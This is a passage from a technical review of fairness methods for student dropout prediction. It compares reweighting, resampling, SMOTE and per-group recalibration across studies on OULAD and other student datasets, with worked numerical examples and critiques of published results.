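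The single model missed Black students less often than White students and falsely flagged Black students more often, a pattern that a higher rate of non-submission would produce. It missed Asian students slightly more often than White students and falsely flagged them clearly more often. Base rates alone do not easily explain that pattern.

Bayer and colleagues did not compare students by deprivation, prior education, earlier attempts or region, although their model used deprivation and prior education. A separate model for students from deprived areas would probably lose little, since the group is large, and gain little too. Separate models for 13 regions look like a bad idea. Repeat students seem the most likely to have a pattern of their own, but they are a small group, so adding an indicator for earlier attempts to one flexible model seems safer than building a second model.

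Bayer and colleagues also removed each attribute from the single model. Without disability, the model missed significantly more disabled students and was less accurate for them. Without ethnicity, it missed fewer Asian students but raised more false alarms about them, while it missed more Black students and raised fewer false alarms about them. They recommended leaving out ethnicity and keeping gender and disability. The advice on ethnicity is hard to reconcile with their view that missing a student is worse than raising a false alarm, since the model missed more Black students without it.

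### What it costs to erase a real gap

Because marks and clicks partly reflect a student's background, some researchers go further and remove information about the group from the model itself. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested this on 27,814 OULAD students, using a model that predicts each student's average mark from week to week rather than dropout. They removed the combination of inputs that best distinguished students in the 30% most deprived areas (33.5% of the students), along with three related combinations.

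Students from the deprived areas averaged 4.7 points lower out of 100. The original model predicted a gap of 4.6 points. The altered model predicted almost none, with deprived students ahead by 0.06 points. Its error was 1.6 to 1.7 times the original's in weeks when a new mark arrived. (In other weeks the error ratio was far larger, but only because the average mark hardly changes and the original model's error was close to zero.)

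The loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the gap is real and the model cannot use group membership directly. To make the average predictions equal, the model has to raise predictions for deprived students, but it can recognise them only by records that look typical of the group. It therefore also raises predictions for better-off students with similar records and lowers them for deprived students whose records look untypical. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is

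extra error = p₀ p₁ Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of students, Δ is the gap that the best model predicts, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. The cheapest correction changes each student's prediction by

change = −(Δ / R²) × (q − p₁)

where q is the probability, judging from the student's record, that they belong to the deprived group. Squaring this change and averaging it over all students gives the first formula, because the variance of q is p₀ p₁ R².

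The inputs explained only 0.4% to 6% of the variation in group membership in the study's datasets. If the figure were 2% for deprivation, removing a 4.6-point gap would change a typical student's predicted mark by about 15 points (the mean squared change would be 0.665 × 0.335 × 0.046² / 0.02 = 0.024). For example, a student whose record made deprivation 40% likely, instead of the average 33.5%, would have their prediction raised by 15 points.

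Removing a predicted gap between groups loses more accuracy when the inputs that identify the group also strongly predict success. On OULAD, the predicted gaps for disability and gender were similar, at 2.9 and 2.4 points, but removing the disability gap lost eight times as much accuracy because the inputs that reveal disability were more closely tied to marks. The formula seems to imply that the loss is highest when the inputs reveal least about the group, but the predicted gap also shrinks in that case, and it reaches zero when they reveal nothing. The loss can never exceed that of giving every student the same average prediction. It grows with the square of the gap removed, so halving a gap loses only a quarter as much accuracy as removing it entirely.

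Equalising the averages adds error in opposite directions, raising deprived students' predicted marks by about 3.1 points and lowering everyone else's by about 1.5. If the university contacts students whose predicted mark is below 40, a deprived student heading for 38 would typically be predicted about 41 and would not be contacted. Risk scores would be distorted in the same way. In the earlier example with base rates of 40% and 60%, erasing the gap would give both groups an average score of 50%, which understates the more deprived group's risk by 10 points. In both cases, the more deprived group would look less in need of help and receive less of it, while its students dropped out as often as before.

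### Whether the model should have the group attribute

The case for leaving attributes out is that two students with identical marks and activity should not get different scores because one lives in a poorer area. Pan and Zhang cite an argument by Shum that a model with such attributes burdens students with their group's history after they have shown their potential by winning a place. The model may also repeat past unfairness if the recorded outcomes reflect it. Cohausz and colleagues recommend leaving the attributes out in most cases, because models rely on them even when they add no accuracy. They still want universities to collect the attributes so that auditors can check the model.

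Others, including Yu and colleagues, argue that leaving out protected attributes is a "colourblind" position that ignores disadvantage. Perrotta's *Colour-blind learning analytics improve the success of marginalised groups* describes the wider debate and notes that the excluded measures are strongly associated with educational success. There is also a statistical argument for keeping them. Hounzinhin and colleagues trained a neural network on Eedi data without information on pupils' family finances. Even before anyone tried to erase information from it, the network overestimated poorer pupils relative to the others, predicting a gap of 4.8 points in correct answers when the real gap was 8.2.

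Hounzinhin and colleagues propose separating prediction from decisions. They argue that the model should predict dropout as accurately as possible for each group, with a correction for each group if necessary, and that the university should build fairness into the rule for who gets help. This seems right for dropout flags, but would be less convincing if the same score affected admission or funding.

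The approach depends on reliable group labels, because help goes to the wrong student when a label is wrong. It also has legal limits. European data protection law treats disability as a special category of data, and the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The Open University's *Promoting Equity in Higher Education* project aims to produce guidance on such questions for British universities, working with the equality and data protection regulators. Its team was still preparing the final version in late 2025.

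A university can train the model with and without an attribute, test both versions on the same later intake, and compare how many non-completers each detects in the group concerned. Using earlier attempts as an input raises little objection because they are part of a student's study record. Prior education is probably worth including at enrolment, when little other data is available, and worth testing again once marks arrive. The deprivation band is a poor guide to individual circumstances, so it makes sense to drop it after a few weeks of activity data unless the model then misses more non-completers from deprived areas. Region is worth testing separately, because without it a model may make worse predictions from low click counts in places with poor internet connections.

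## Reweighting the training data

A university that finds a gap between groups can change how much each past student's record counts in training, without changing the model's inputs. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) sets out the standard method, known as reweighting, which gives some records more weight than others so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. The model is then less likely to give one group higher risk scores than another. This helps if the recorded outcomes are unfair to a group, but it can do harm if the group really does need more support.

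### How the weights work

A student's weight depends only on their group and their outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1. P(group) cancels, so the weight equals the outcome's overall rate divided by its rate within the group.

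In the earlier example, 40% of 1,000 less deprived students and 60% of 1,000 more deprived students do not complete, so the overall non-completion rate is 50%. The weight for a less deprived non-completer is 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25.

| Group | Outcome | Students | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less deprived | Do not complete | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Less deprived | Complete | 600 | 0.833 | 500 |
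| More deprived | Do not complete | 600 | 0.833 | 500 |
| More deprived | Complete | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 50%. The scores the model learns depend on whether group membership is one of its inputs. The example has two kinds of student, with true risks of 20% and 70%. Without group membership as an input, the model pools each kind across both groups. Among the higher-risk students, the weighted count is 817 non-completers out of 1,217, which gives a score of 0.67. Among the lower-risk students, it is 183 out of 783, or 0.23.

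A model that can see the group learns a separate score for each kind of student in each group:

| Group | True risk | Score if the group is hidden | Score if the group is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less deprived | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Less deprived | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| More deprived | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| More deprived | 70% | 67% | 61% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both versions flag exactly the same students as the original model, so the gaps in detection and false alarms do not change. The order of the list can change, however. With 300 places, the original model gave about 100 to the less deprived group and 200 to the more deprived group. With the group visible to the model, the 400 less deprived students who score 78% come first and take all 300 places. The detection rate becomes 52.5% for the less deprived group and zero for the more deprived group. The university still reaches 210 non-completers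 in total, so overall measures of success would not show the change.

The subgroup measures give mixed results. The gap in average scores falls from 20 points to 4, an apparent improvement. AUC and ABROCA do not change because the order within each group is the same. Calibration error rises from zero to about 0.07 in one group and 0.08 in the other, and MADD rises from 0.8 to its maximum of 2 because the groups no longer share any scores.

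### What the method assumes

Kamiran and Calders were concerned with unfair records. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau has files showing which applicants companies hired, but the companies had systematically favoured white men for board posts, so the files partly reflect prejudice. In their worked example, four of five men and two of five women get the job. Reweighting gives each hired woman a weight of 1.5 and the one rejected man a weight of 2, so that a model trained on these records does not learn to prefer men.

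In most dropout cases, nobody decided that the student should leave. If students from deprived areas withdraw more often because they are short of money or time, a warning system ought to pick up the higher rate, but reweighting treats it as an error to remove.

Kamiran and Calders also designed the method for models that use the group during training but not when scoring new people. The damage in the last column of the table above comes from breaking that assumption, as a university does whenever it adds these weights to a model that has the deprivation band as an input. Leaving the group out of the inputs does not fully protect against unequal predictions either, since other inputs may stand in for it. In Kamiran and Calders' tests, removing the sensitive attribute cut the gap in favourable predictions from 34.9 to 17.9 points on Dutch census data, but left it at about 16.5 points on American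 census data.

For fitting procedures that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling, which duplicates records from combinations of group and outcome with weights above 1 and removes records from those with weights below 1. Uniform resampling picks the records at random, while preferential resampling picks those closest to the boundary between the two outcomes. They reported the best results from preferential resampling and from a more drastic method that changes the recorded outcomes of borderline cases. For dropout, that method would record some students who left as having finished, which would be hard to defend.

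They altered only the training data and always tested on untouched records, a rule that several later studies broke.

### Who pays for the smaller gap

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm in simulations modelled on medical prediction. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, and the event to predict was somewhat more common in one group. They trained six kinds of model with and without reweighting, used a threshold of 0.5, and repeated the exercise 3,000 times. The results for logistic regression depended heavily on the size of the group with the higher base rate:

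| Size of the higher-risk group | Rise in its missed-case rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of people | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| 80% of people | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the 20% case, the model missed 30.7% of cases in the smaller, higher-risk group before reweighting and 36.8% after. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, which an audit would normally report as a success, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from the model missing more cases in the higher-risk group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The other models showed the same pattern, with the smaller group's miss rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree that started with a gap of only 0.3 points ended up with one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

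The reason small groups lose most is that reweighting pulls every group towards the overall base rate, which is mostly set by the largest group. For a correctly specified logistic regression that includes the group, Ionescu and colleagues give the exact size of the pull:

change in log-odds = logit(overall base rate) − logit(group's base rate)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the two-group example, the change in log-odds for the more deprived group is 0 − 0.405. A risk of 70% has log-odds of 0.847, which fall to 0.442, or a risk of 61%, as in the table of scores. For the less deprived group, the log-odds rise by 0.405, so a risk of 70% becomes 78%.

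Real base rates often differ by less. Yu and colleagues found that 17.0% of high-need and 12.8% of other residential students dropped out, about 15% overall. Reweighting would give high-need dropouts a weight of 0.89 and other dropouts 1.18, with everyone else within 3% of 1. If the model's scores were accurate beforehand and financial need was one of its inputs, a high-need student with a 40% risk would then score about 37%, and another student with the same risk would score 45%. That gap is enough to change which students are selected when places are few. Yu and colleagues left testing correction methods to future work, and proposed comparing the effects on their models with and without the protected attributes. The formula implies that reweighting should clearly affect the models with the attributes but barely change those without them, because the other inputs were not proxies for financial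 need.

Repeat students in OULAD closely fit the harmful case because they are a small group and probably have a higher base rate. Suppose 13% of students are repeating a course and 65% of them do not complete it, compared with 51% of first-time students. After reweighting, a repeat student with a true risk of 70% would score 58%, while a first-time student with the same risk would score 71%, so nearly all of the adjustment falls on the repeat students.

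The simulations are a limited guide to dropout. Their models were far more accurate than any early warning model (logistic regression had an AUC of 0.96), the other inputs were unrelated to the group, and the outcomes were recorded correctly. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if a group's cases are under-recorded, for example because doctors screen its members less often, its base rate looks too low, and reweighting may partly correct that. Unrecorded support, as at the Ontario college, could also lower a group's recorded base rate, and raising that group's scores would then be right. A university would need evidence that this had happened before using it to justify reweighting.

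The weights are also subject to sampling noise. If the overall base rate is 50% and a group of 20 students happens to include 5 non-completers, each of those 5 gets a weight of 2, even if the group's true rate is also 50%. Balancing several characteristics at once makes the weights noisier. Ten deprivation bands, thirteen regions and two outcomes give 260 combinations, with an average of about 125 OULAD registrations in each. Adding five levels of prior qualification lowers the average to about 25.

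### Four remedies on OULAD

Opoku and colleagues tested reweighting on OULAD alongside three other remedies, and deprivation was one of the characteristics they checked. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, XGBoost, on 25,690 students to predict who would pass, using ten-fold cross-validation. The AUCs were 0.833 and 0.843, and the accuracies 75% and 74%. They then applied four remedies:

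- reweighting, with the formula above
- dropping the group attribute from the inputs
- adjusting the inputs so that each has the same distribution in every group, which would give, say, the median student in each group the same number of clicks
- calibrated equalised odds, the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which replaces some students' scores with their group's average after training

The charted results are for logistic regression. Before any remedy, the true positive rate was slightly higher for the group labelled privileged. Most of the remedies brought the deprivation gap close to zero, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students whom the model classifies correctly. Dropping the deprivation band worked best for the deprivation gap, and adjusting the inputs worked best for gender, age and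 disability. Calibrated equalised odds did worst, with lower accuracy and a wider gap for deprivation, age and disability.

The poor result for calibrated equalised odds is unsurprising. Every student given the group's average score falls on the same side of the threshold, whatever their marks and clicks. The method also aims to equalise average scores among students with the same outcome, whereas the chart measures the share of students above a threshold, and the two can move in opposite directions.

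The good results for the other three are harder to interpret. Opoku and colleagues chose their fairness measure, the gap in true positive rates, so that struggling students in every group would have the same chance of being identified. But they define sensitivity, another name for the true positive rate, as the share of *passing* students the model gets right. On that definition, they closed the gap in how often passing students are wrongly flagged. The gap in how often struggling students are identified could have stayed the same or grown.

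The deprivation labels are also probably reversed. If so, students from more deprived areas originally had either slightly fewer false alarms (if passing is the positive class) or a slightly higher detection rate (if failing is). The remedies would then have removed a small advantage from the students they were meant to protect.

Opoku and colleagues describe the deprivation gap only as slight, so it is unclear how small it was. With their sample, a gap would need to be roughly 1.5 to 2 points to be distinguishable from chance. They also chose the best remedy for each characteristic using the same results they reported, so some of the apparent success of those remedies is probably luck.

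The model also could not serve as an early warning system, because its inputs included each student's average mark, total clicks and number of assessments, all apparently counted over the whole course. A university has those totals only when it is too late to help. The nine inputs seem to be these three plus earlier attempts, credits studied and the four demographic characteristics, with nothing to identify the course. Eight submitted assessments could be all the work on one course and half the work on another, which may be why the model was right only 75% of the time even with a whole course of data. Dropping the deprivation band should change little when so much study data is available, as Cohausz and colleagues found on the same dataset.

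The accuracy figure does not match the paper's own results table, which gives the original logistic regression a recall of 0.70 for failing students and 0.79 for passing students, an average of 0.745 rather than 0.78. A better threshold probably does not explain the difference, because an AUC of 0.833 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most 0.75 if the scores in each outcome group followed bell curves of equal width. The chart may show some other quantity. It is still useful for comparing the remedies, and it suggests that reweighting reduced accuracy only slightly, but 0.78 should not be quoted as the accuracy of a corrected model.

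### Reweighting and resampling on other student data

American high-school data show how little reweighting does when base rates are nearly equal. Wongvorachan, Bulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Bias Mitigation Techniques for Educational Classification Tasks*, predicted dropout among 16,136 pupils with a decision tree and compared boys with girls. The original false-alarm rate for girls was 53% of the rate for boys. (The paper interprets this as more false alarms for girls, but its own formula divides the girls' rate by the boys'.)

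All the weights lay between 0.994 and 1.007, and the reweighted model gave the same results as the original. This is expected, because the formula can correct only a difference in base rates, and boys and girls had almost the same base rate after the researchers balanced the data. The published weights also contain an error. Both of the girls' weights are below 1 and both of the boys' are above 1, but each group's weights must average 1. Swapping the labels on the two weights for pupils who stayed fixes the error.

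Both kinds of resampling closed the false-alarm gap almost completely, but accuracy fell from about 84% to 45.9%. Half the test pupils were dropouts, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy below that suggests a fault in the procedure more than a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The false-alarm rates were equal because the model no longer distinguished dropouts from other pupils.

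The researchers created synthetic dropouts and removed other pupils before splitting the data, because their software needed training and test sets of equal size. This means the test set could contain synthetic pupils blended from real pupils in the training set, so the 84% is probably too high.

In *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, Lin and Stinar tried reweighting on four small datasets. They predicted whether students would pass and compared the results for men and women. They also tried SMOTE, a common way of making synthetic records. SMOTE picks a student with the rarer outcome, finds a similar student with the same outcome, and creates a new record at a random point between them. The table gives AUC and the average odds difference, which is ideally zero.

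| Dataset | Students | Original | Reweighting | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics course | 714 | 0.63, gap 0.05 | 0.70, gap 0.06 | 0.68, gap 0.05 |
| Portuguese language | 649 | 0.63, gap −0.10 | 0.63, gap −0.01 | 0.65, gap −0.14 |
| Mathematics | 395 | 0.58, gap 0.27 | 0.61, gap 0.04 | 0.63, gap 0.32 |
| End-of-term grades | 145 | 0.77, gap −0.15 | 0.60, gap −0.07 | 0.51, gap −0.36 |

Reweighting narrowed the gap in three of the four datasets, while SMOTE widened it in three and narrowed it in none. Reweighting may not have caused its most promising result, the drop in the mathematics gap from 0.27 to 0.04. Because 57% of the men and 50% of the women passed, the weights must all have been between 0.93 and 1.09, and such mild weights would rarely change the gap that much in a stable model. This model's AUC was 0.58, barely better than chance, and retraining it on slightly different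 data might have moved the gap as much. In the smallest dataset, each test fold had only 29 students, and the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.60 with reweighting. Lin and Stinar stress that fairness sometimes improved while AUC fell, and that one fairness measure could improve while another got worse.

### Adding copies and synthetic students

Studies do not always distinguish between the different purposes of oversampling. Adding records from a small group makes the model give more weight to that group's patterns, while adding records with the rarer outcome raises everyone's risk scores. Unlike reweighting, neither method removes the link between group and outcome.

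In *Unbias me! Mitigating Algorithmic Bias for Less-studied Demographic Groups*, Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues (2023) oversampled small groups of school pupils in data from a German spelling platform. Their models predicted after every sentence whether a pupil would abandon the exercise, a much milder event than leaving a course. A survey of 2,749 users recorded background details that universities seldom have, including whether a parent had finished high school, the pupil's first language and the number of books at home. The researchers counted any gap above 5 points as unfair.

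For parental education, oversampling with SMOTE improved ABROCA but widened the gap in false alarms and lowered accuracy. For first language, it widened the gaps and lowered accuracy. For books at home, it increased the neural network's gap in missed users from 4.2 to 8.4 points around sentences 20 to 29, and the network's accuracy often dropped below 70%, compared with 87% at best before oversampling. Those figures are noisy because only 149 users had fewer than ten books at home, but the gap also widened at that stage for the other two kinds of model.

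Training separate models closed the gender gap but widened the gaps for the other three characteristics. Separate models also did worse for Asian and Black students at the Open University. Changing the models' settings and keeping the fairest version worked best. This closed nearly all the gaps for parental education and first language, but the neural network's accuracy fell from 87% to under 80%. The researchers had up to 180 combinations of settings to choose from for the decision tree alone, so the fairest version will look fair partly by chance. A university would need to check it on pupils whose data wasn't used to choose it.

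In *Evaluating the Impact of SMOTE-Based Data Balancing on Decision Bias*, Endahti, Hariguna and Saputra (2026) used SMOTE to add synthetic dropouts to the training data. They used public records of 3,630 students who had graduated or dropped out, apparently the same ones that Choi and colleagues analysed. They trained an XGBoost model with and without SMOTE and compared the two versions on 726 test students.

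| | Without SMOTE | With SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| AUC | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Dropouts missed | 26 of 284 | 27 of 284 |
| False alarms | 24 of 442 | 29 of 442 |
| Gender gap in detection rates | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

Endahti and colleagues describe this as a slight gain in fairness for a small loss of accuracy, and note that they did not test whether the gain was statistically significant. The published figures fit exactly if the gender with the higher detection rate had 154 dropouts in the test set, of whom the model found 142 without SMOTE and 141 with it, while it found 116 of the other gender's 130 dropouts both times. On these counts, the gap narrowed because the model missed one more student in the first group, and students in the other group were no more likely to get help.

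Balancing the outcomes increased false alarms but not the detection rate, though it should have increased both. Raising the share of dropouts in the training data from 39% to 50% multiplies the odds in every score by about 1.56, so a student with a true risk of 40% would score about 51%. That is much the same as lowering the threshold for everyone, which a university could do without creating synthetic students.

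*Bias-Aware Machine Learning for Student Dropout Prediction* (2025) reports more favourable results from comparing six models by gender, marital status and whether the student was displaced. After SMOTE, detection of dropouts among displaced students improved significantly, and the gaps narrowed for all three characteristics. The best model changed from CatBoost before balancing to XGBoost after, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the synthetic records with the effect of switching models.

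### Which gaps shrank, and at what cost

| Test | Remedy | Gap that shrank | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionescu and colleagues, simulated | Reweighting | Missed cases, 10.3 to 2.1 points | 6.1 points more missed cases in the small higher-risk group |
| Opoku and colleagues, OULAD | Reweighting and two others | True positive rates by deprivation, slight to near zero | Little accuracy |
| Wongvorachan and colleagues, by sex | Reweighting | None | None |
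| Wongvorachan and colleagues, by sex | Resampling | False alarms, almost closed | Accuracy below chance |
| Lin and Stinar, by gender | Reweighting | Average odds, in three of four datasets | AUC down from 0.77 to 0.60 in one |
| Rzepka and colleagues, by parental education | Oversampling the group | ABROCA | Wider false-alarm gap, lower accuracy |
| Endahti and colleagues, by gender | Synthetic dropouts | Detection, 3.0 to 2.3 points | One more missed dropout, five more false alarms |

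Most of the gaps that shrank were measured at a threshold, where a gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Only the simulations distinguish between these causes, and in them most of the narrowing came from worse results for the higher-risk group when that group was small. None of the tests in the table checked calibration by group, where the damage in the two-group example is clearest. None covered students repeating a course or compared regions, and the only evidence on home-area deprivation is the doubtful OULAD test.

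For a model that directs help, reweighting by group and outcome therefore seems justified only when a university has reason to think its records understate one group's need. If the concern is that a group is too small for the model to learn its patterns, the university can instead give every record from that group the same extra weight, a gentler option that Rzepka and colleagues mention. The group's patterns then count for more in training, but its base rate is unchanged, so the weighting should not cause a model that uses group membership as an input to understate the group's risk.

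Any of these methods takes little effort to test. A university can train the model with and without the weights on earlier course runs, score an unaltered later run with both versions, and flag the same number of students each time. It should then count the non-completers flagged in each group. If the gap between groups has narrowed but the count for the worse-served group has not risen, the weights have not helped either group.

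## Recalibrating scores and changing thresholds

A university that buys its model usually can't retrain it, as reweighting requires, but it can still recalibrate the scores or change the threshold. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed outcomes, either for all students together or separately for each group. Changing the threshold alters who is flagged without changing the scores. Recalibration can close a gap in detection rates that comes from wrong scores, but it can't make a model better at telling one group's non-completers from its completers. Separate thresholds can equalise detection rates, mostly by flagging more students in one group and fewer in another.

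### How to recalibrate a model

Both standard methods need a calibration set of past students whose outcomes are known and whose records were not used to train the model. A model fits its training records better than new ones, so a correction learned from the training records would push scores too close to 0 and 1, according to *Probability calibration*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn.

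Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the calibration set, with the model's score f as the only input:

recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B))

The fitting procedure chooses A and B, and the university then applies the formula to every new student. A is normally negative, so students with higher original scores still have higher recalibrated scores. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes a safeguard for small calibration sets. With n non-completers and m completers, the method codes each non-completer as (n + 1)/(n + 2) rather than 1, and each completer as 1/(m + 2) rather than 0. For 40 non-completers and 60 completers, the codes are 0.976 and 0.016, which stops the curve from becoming too certain when there is little data.

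Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the students by score and gives each one a starting value of 1 for not completing or 0 for completing. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure groups those students and gives them all the group's average, and it continues until no value is lower than the one before. Suppose six students, from lowest score to highest, have starting values of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so they form a group with an average of 0.5. The fourth is below 0.5, so it joins the group and the average becomes 0.33. The final values are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1, and a new student gets the value of the group that their score falls into.

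As in this example, the method often gives the lowest block a risk of exactly 0 and the highest a risk of exactly 1, sometimes based on one student. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, smooth the averages to avoid this weakness.

Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the two methods on eight prediction problems, none about students, and Platt scaling did better when the calibration set had fewer than about 2,000 cases. The dividing line in scikit-learn's guidance is about 1,000. A fifth of OULAD contains about 850 repeat registrations and an average of 500 registrations per region, so Platt scaling is the safer choice for those groups.

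When a developer balances the training data by discarding records with the common outcome, the odds in every score rise by about the same factor. A university that knows this factor can correct the scores by dividing the odds by it. Platt scaling cannot make this correction exactly, because it makes the corrected log-odds a straight-line function of the score, not of the score's log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that the method therefore cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model trained on such data. It usually still helps, because the uncorrected scores are so far from the true probabilities.

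Some types of model need more recalibration than others. In da Silva and colleagues' OULAD benchmark, the average gap between predicted and observed withdrawal was 0.012 to 0.016 for a forest of decision trees, but 0.124 to 0.218 for a boosted-tree model.

### One correction for everyone or one per group

In the running example, 600 students in the less deprived group have a true dropout risk of 20% and 400 have a risk of 70%. In the more deprived group, 200 have a risk of 20% and 800 have a risk of 70%. Suppose the model gives those 800 students a score of 0.5 and scores everyone else correctly. The table shows how each correction would change the scores, given a large enough calibration set.

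| Group | True risk | Model's score | One Platt curve for all | One isotonic correction for all | Separate correction per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less deprived | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Less deprived | 70% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| More deprived | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| More deprived | 70% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A single Platt curve for both groups raises the understated scores too little and makes the correct ones wrong. A more deprived student with a 70% risk still scores 0.60, while a less deprived student with the same risk scores 0.81. A single isotonic correction works perfectly here, but only because no less deprived student scores 0.5. If another 400 less deprived students had a correct score of 0.5, the pooled dropout rate at that score would be 63%. Everyone there would then get 0.63, which is too high for the less deprived students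 and too low for the more deprived ones.

Fitting a separate correction for each group solves this. For the more deprived group, Platt scaling gives A = −7.45 and B = 2.88, which leaves a score of 0.2 unchanged and raises 0.5 to 0.7. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested a simpler, straight-line correction for each group on school pupils. In schools not used for training, the average prediction was compatible with the average outcome for both groups in all five splits of the data. In one split, the correction moved the predicted gap between the groups from 0.089 to 0.096, closer to the observed 0.098. In another, it overshot, moving the predicted gap from 0.021 to 0.032 when the observed gap was 0.022.

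The university must know each student's group whenever it scores them. For the OULAD students with no recorded deprivation band, it would have to use the pooled correction or fit a separate one for "band unknown".

Even when a model's scores are wrong on average for a group, correcting them by group is not always right. Modenesi and colleagues distinguish models that err differently for similar people in two groups from models that err for everyone of a certain kind, when people of that kind are more common in one group. Suppose a model understates the risk of anyone who studies offline, and students from deprived areas are more likely to study offline. Correcting by deprivation would raise the scores of all deprived students, including those who study online, and leave better-off offline students with scores that are too low. Averages can hide such errors even after recalibration. When Modenesi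 and colleagues audited two recalibrated models that read chest X-rays, they found no detectable overall error, but errors in opposite directions for different kinds of patient.

Corrections also go out of date. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a 2026 paper on models that hide group membership, points out that scores calibrated to a group's old base rate become too high or too low when that rate changes. If better support cut non-completion among more deprived students from 60% to 50%, a score of 0.7 might mean a risk of only about 61%. A university should therefore refit the correction every year on its most recent completed intake. In OULAD, an auditor could train the model on students from the first two start dates, fit the correction on the third and test it on the fourth.

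### Why recalibration cannot close an AUC gap

Let g be a correction that is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always becomes a higher recalibrated score. For any two students in a group with scores s and t,

g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and g(s) = g(t) exactly when s = t.

AUC depends only on how often a non-completer scores above a completer and how often the two tie. The correction changes neither, so AUC stays the same. The ROC curve also stays the same, because the students who score above t before the correction are exactly those who score above g(t) after it. The group can still reach every pair of detection and false-alarm rates it could reach before, but at a different threshold. This holds in each group even if each has its own correction, so the AUC gap and ABROCA don't change either.

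With the understated scores and a threshold of 0.6, the model flags none of the more deprived students. Recalibration by group changes this:

| Measure | Less deprived | More deprived, before | More deprived, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 0% | 93.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The list now includes the 560 non-completers it previously left out. The gap in false alarms has grown from 20 to 40 points, as the impossibility results predict when scores are calibrated and base rates differ. Anyone auditing only false alarms would therefore judge the repair a failure.

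Recalibration can change how students from different groups rank against each other, which matters when places are scarce. If 300 places were allocated using the miscalibrated scores, all of them would go to the 400 less deprived students scored at 0.7. After recalibration, about 200 would go to the more deprived group, as in the original example.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception to the proof because it merges neighbouring scores into ties. Berta and colleagues prove that, on the calibration set, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one (the curve with its dents filled in), so AUC stays the same or rises there. In the example with six students, it rises from 0.78 to 0.89, but much of this gain would vanish on new students because the correction was fitted to these six students' outcomes. The ties can be a nuisance in a ranked list. If a small group's correction has only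 four or five steps, many students share the score at which places run out.

Platt scaling can also reverse the ranking of students in a very small group. This happens if the non-completers in the calibration set have, by chance, slightly lower scores than the completers, which makes A positive. An auditor should check the sign of A before using any group's curve.

### Recalibrating a model at enrolment

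Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues compared a dropout model before and after calibration, using data on computer engineering students at an unnamed European university. Of 881 students who started between 2009 and 2017, 667 had complete enough records, and 286 of those (43%) did not return for a second year. The model's inputs were gender, age, nationality, the type and location of the student's high school, and the admission grade.

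The researchers trained a small neural network on 409 students who had started by 2013 and tested it on 258 who started later. The AUC was 0.77 for dropout and 0.78 for a broader outcome that included failing at least four first-year subjects. The table gives the dropout results by group. "Missed" and "false alarm" are the generalised rates, based on average scores.

| Group | AUC, before | AUC, after | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarm, before | False alarm, after |
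|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Other school | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| School in the same state | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| School in another state | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Lower admission grade | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Higher admission grade | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

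Calibration widened the gaps between students with lower and higher admission grades, from 14 to 26 points for missed dropouts and from 11 to 21 for false alarms. Before calibration, nearly all the scores were low, so the two groups scored similarly. Calibration spread the scores out, and they then reflected the higher dropout rate among students with lower grades (49% against 37%). Both gaps by school type widened by about 4 points, while the false-alarm gap by school location narrowed slightly.

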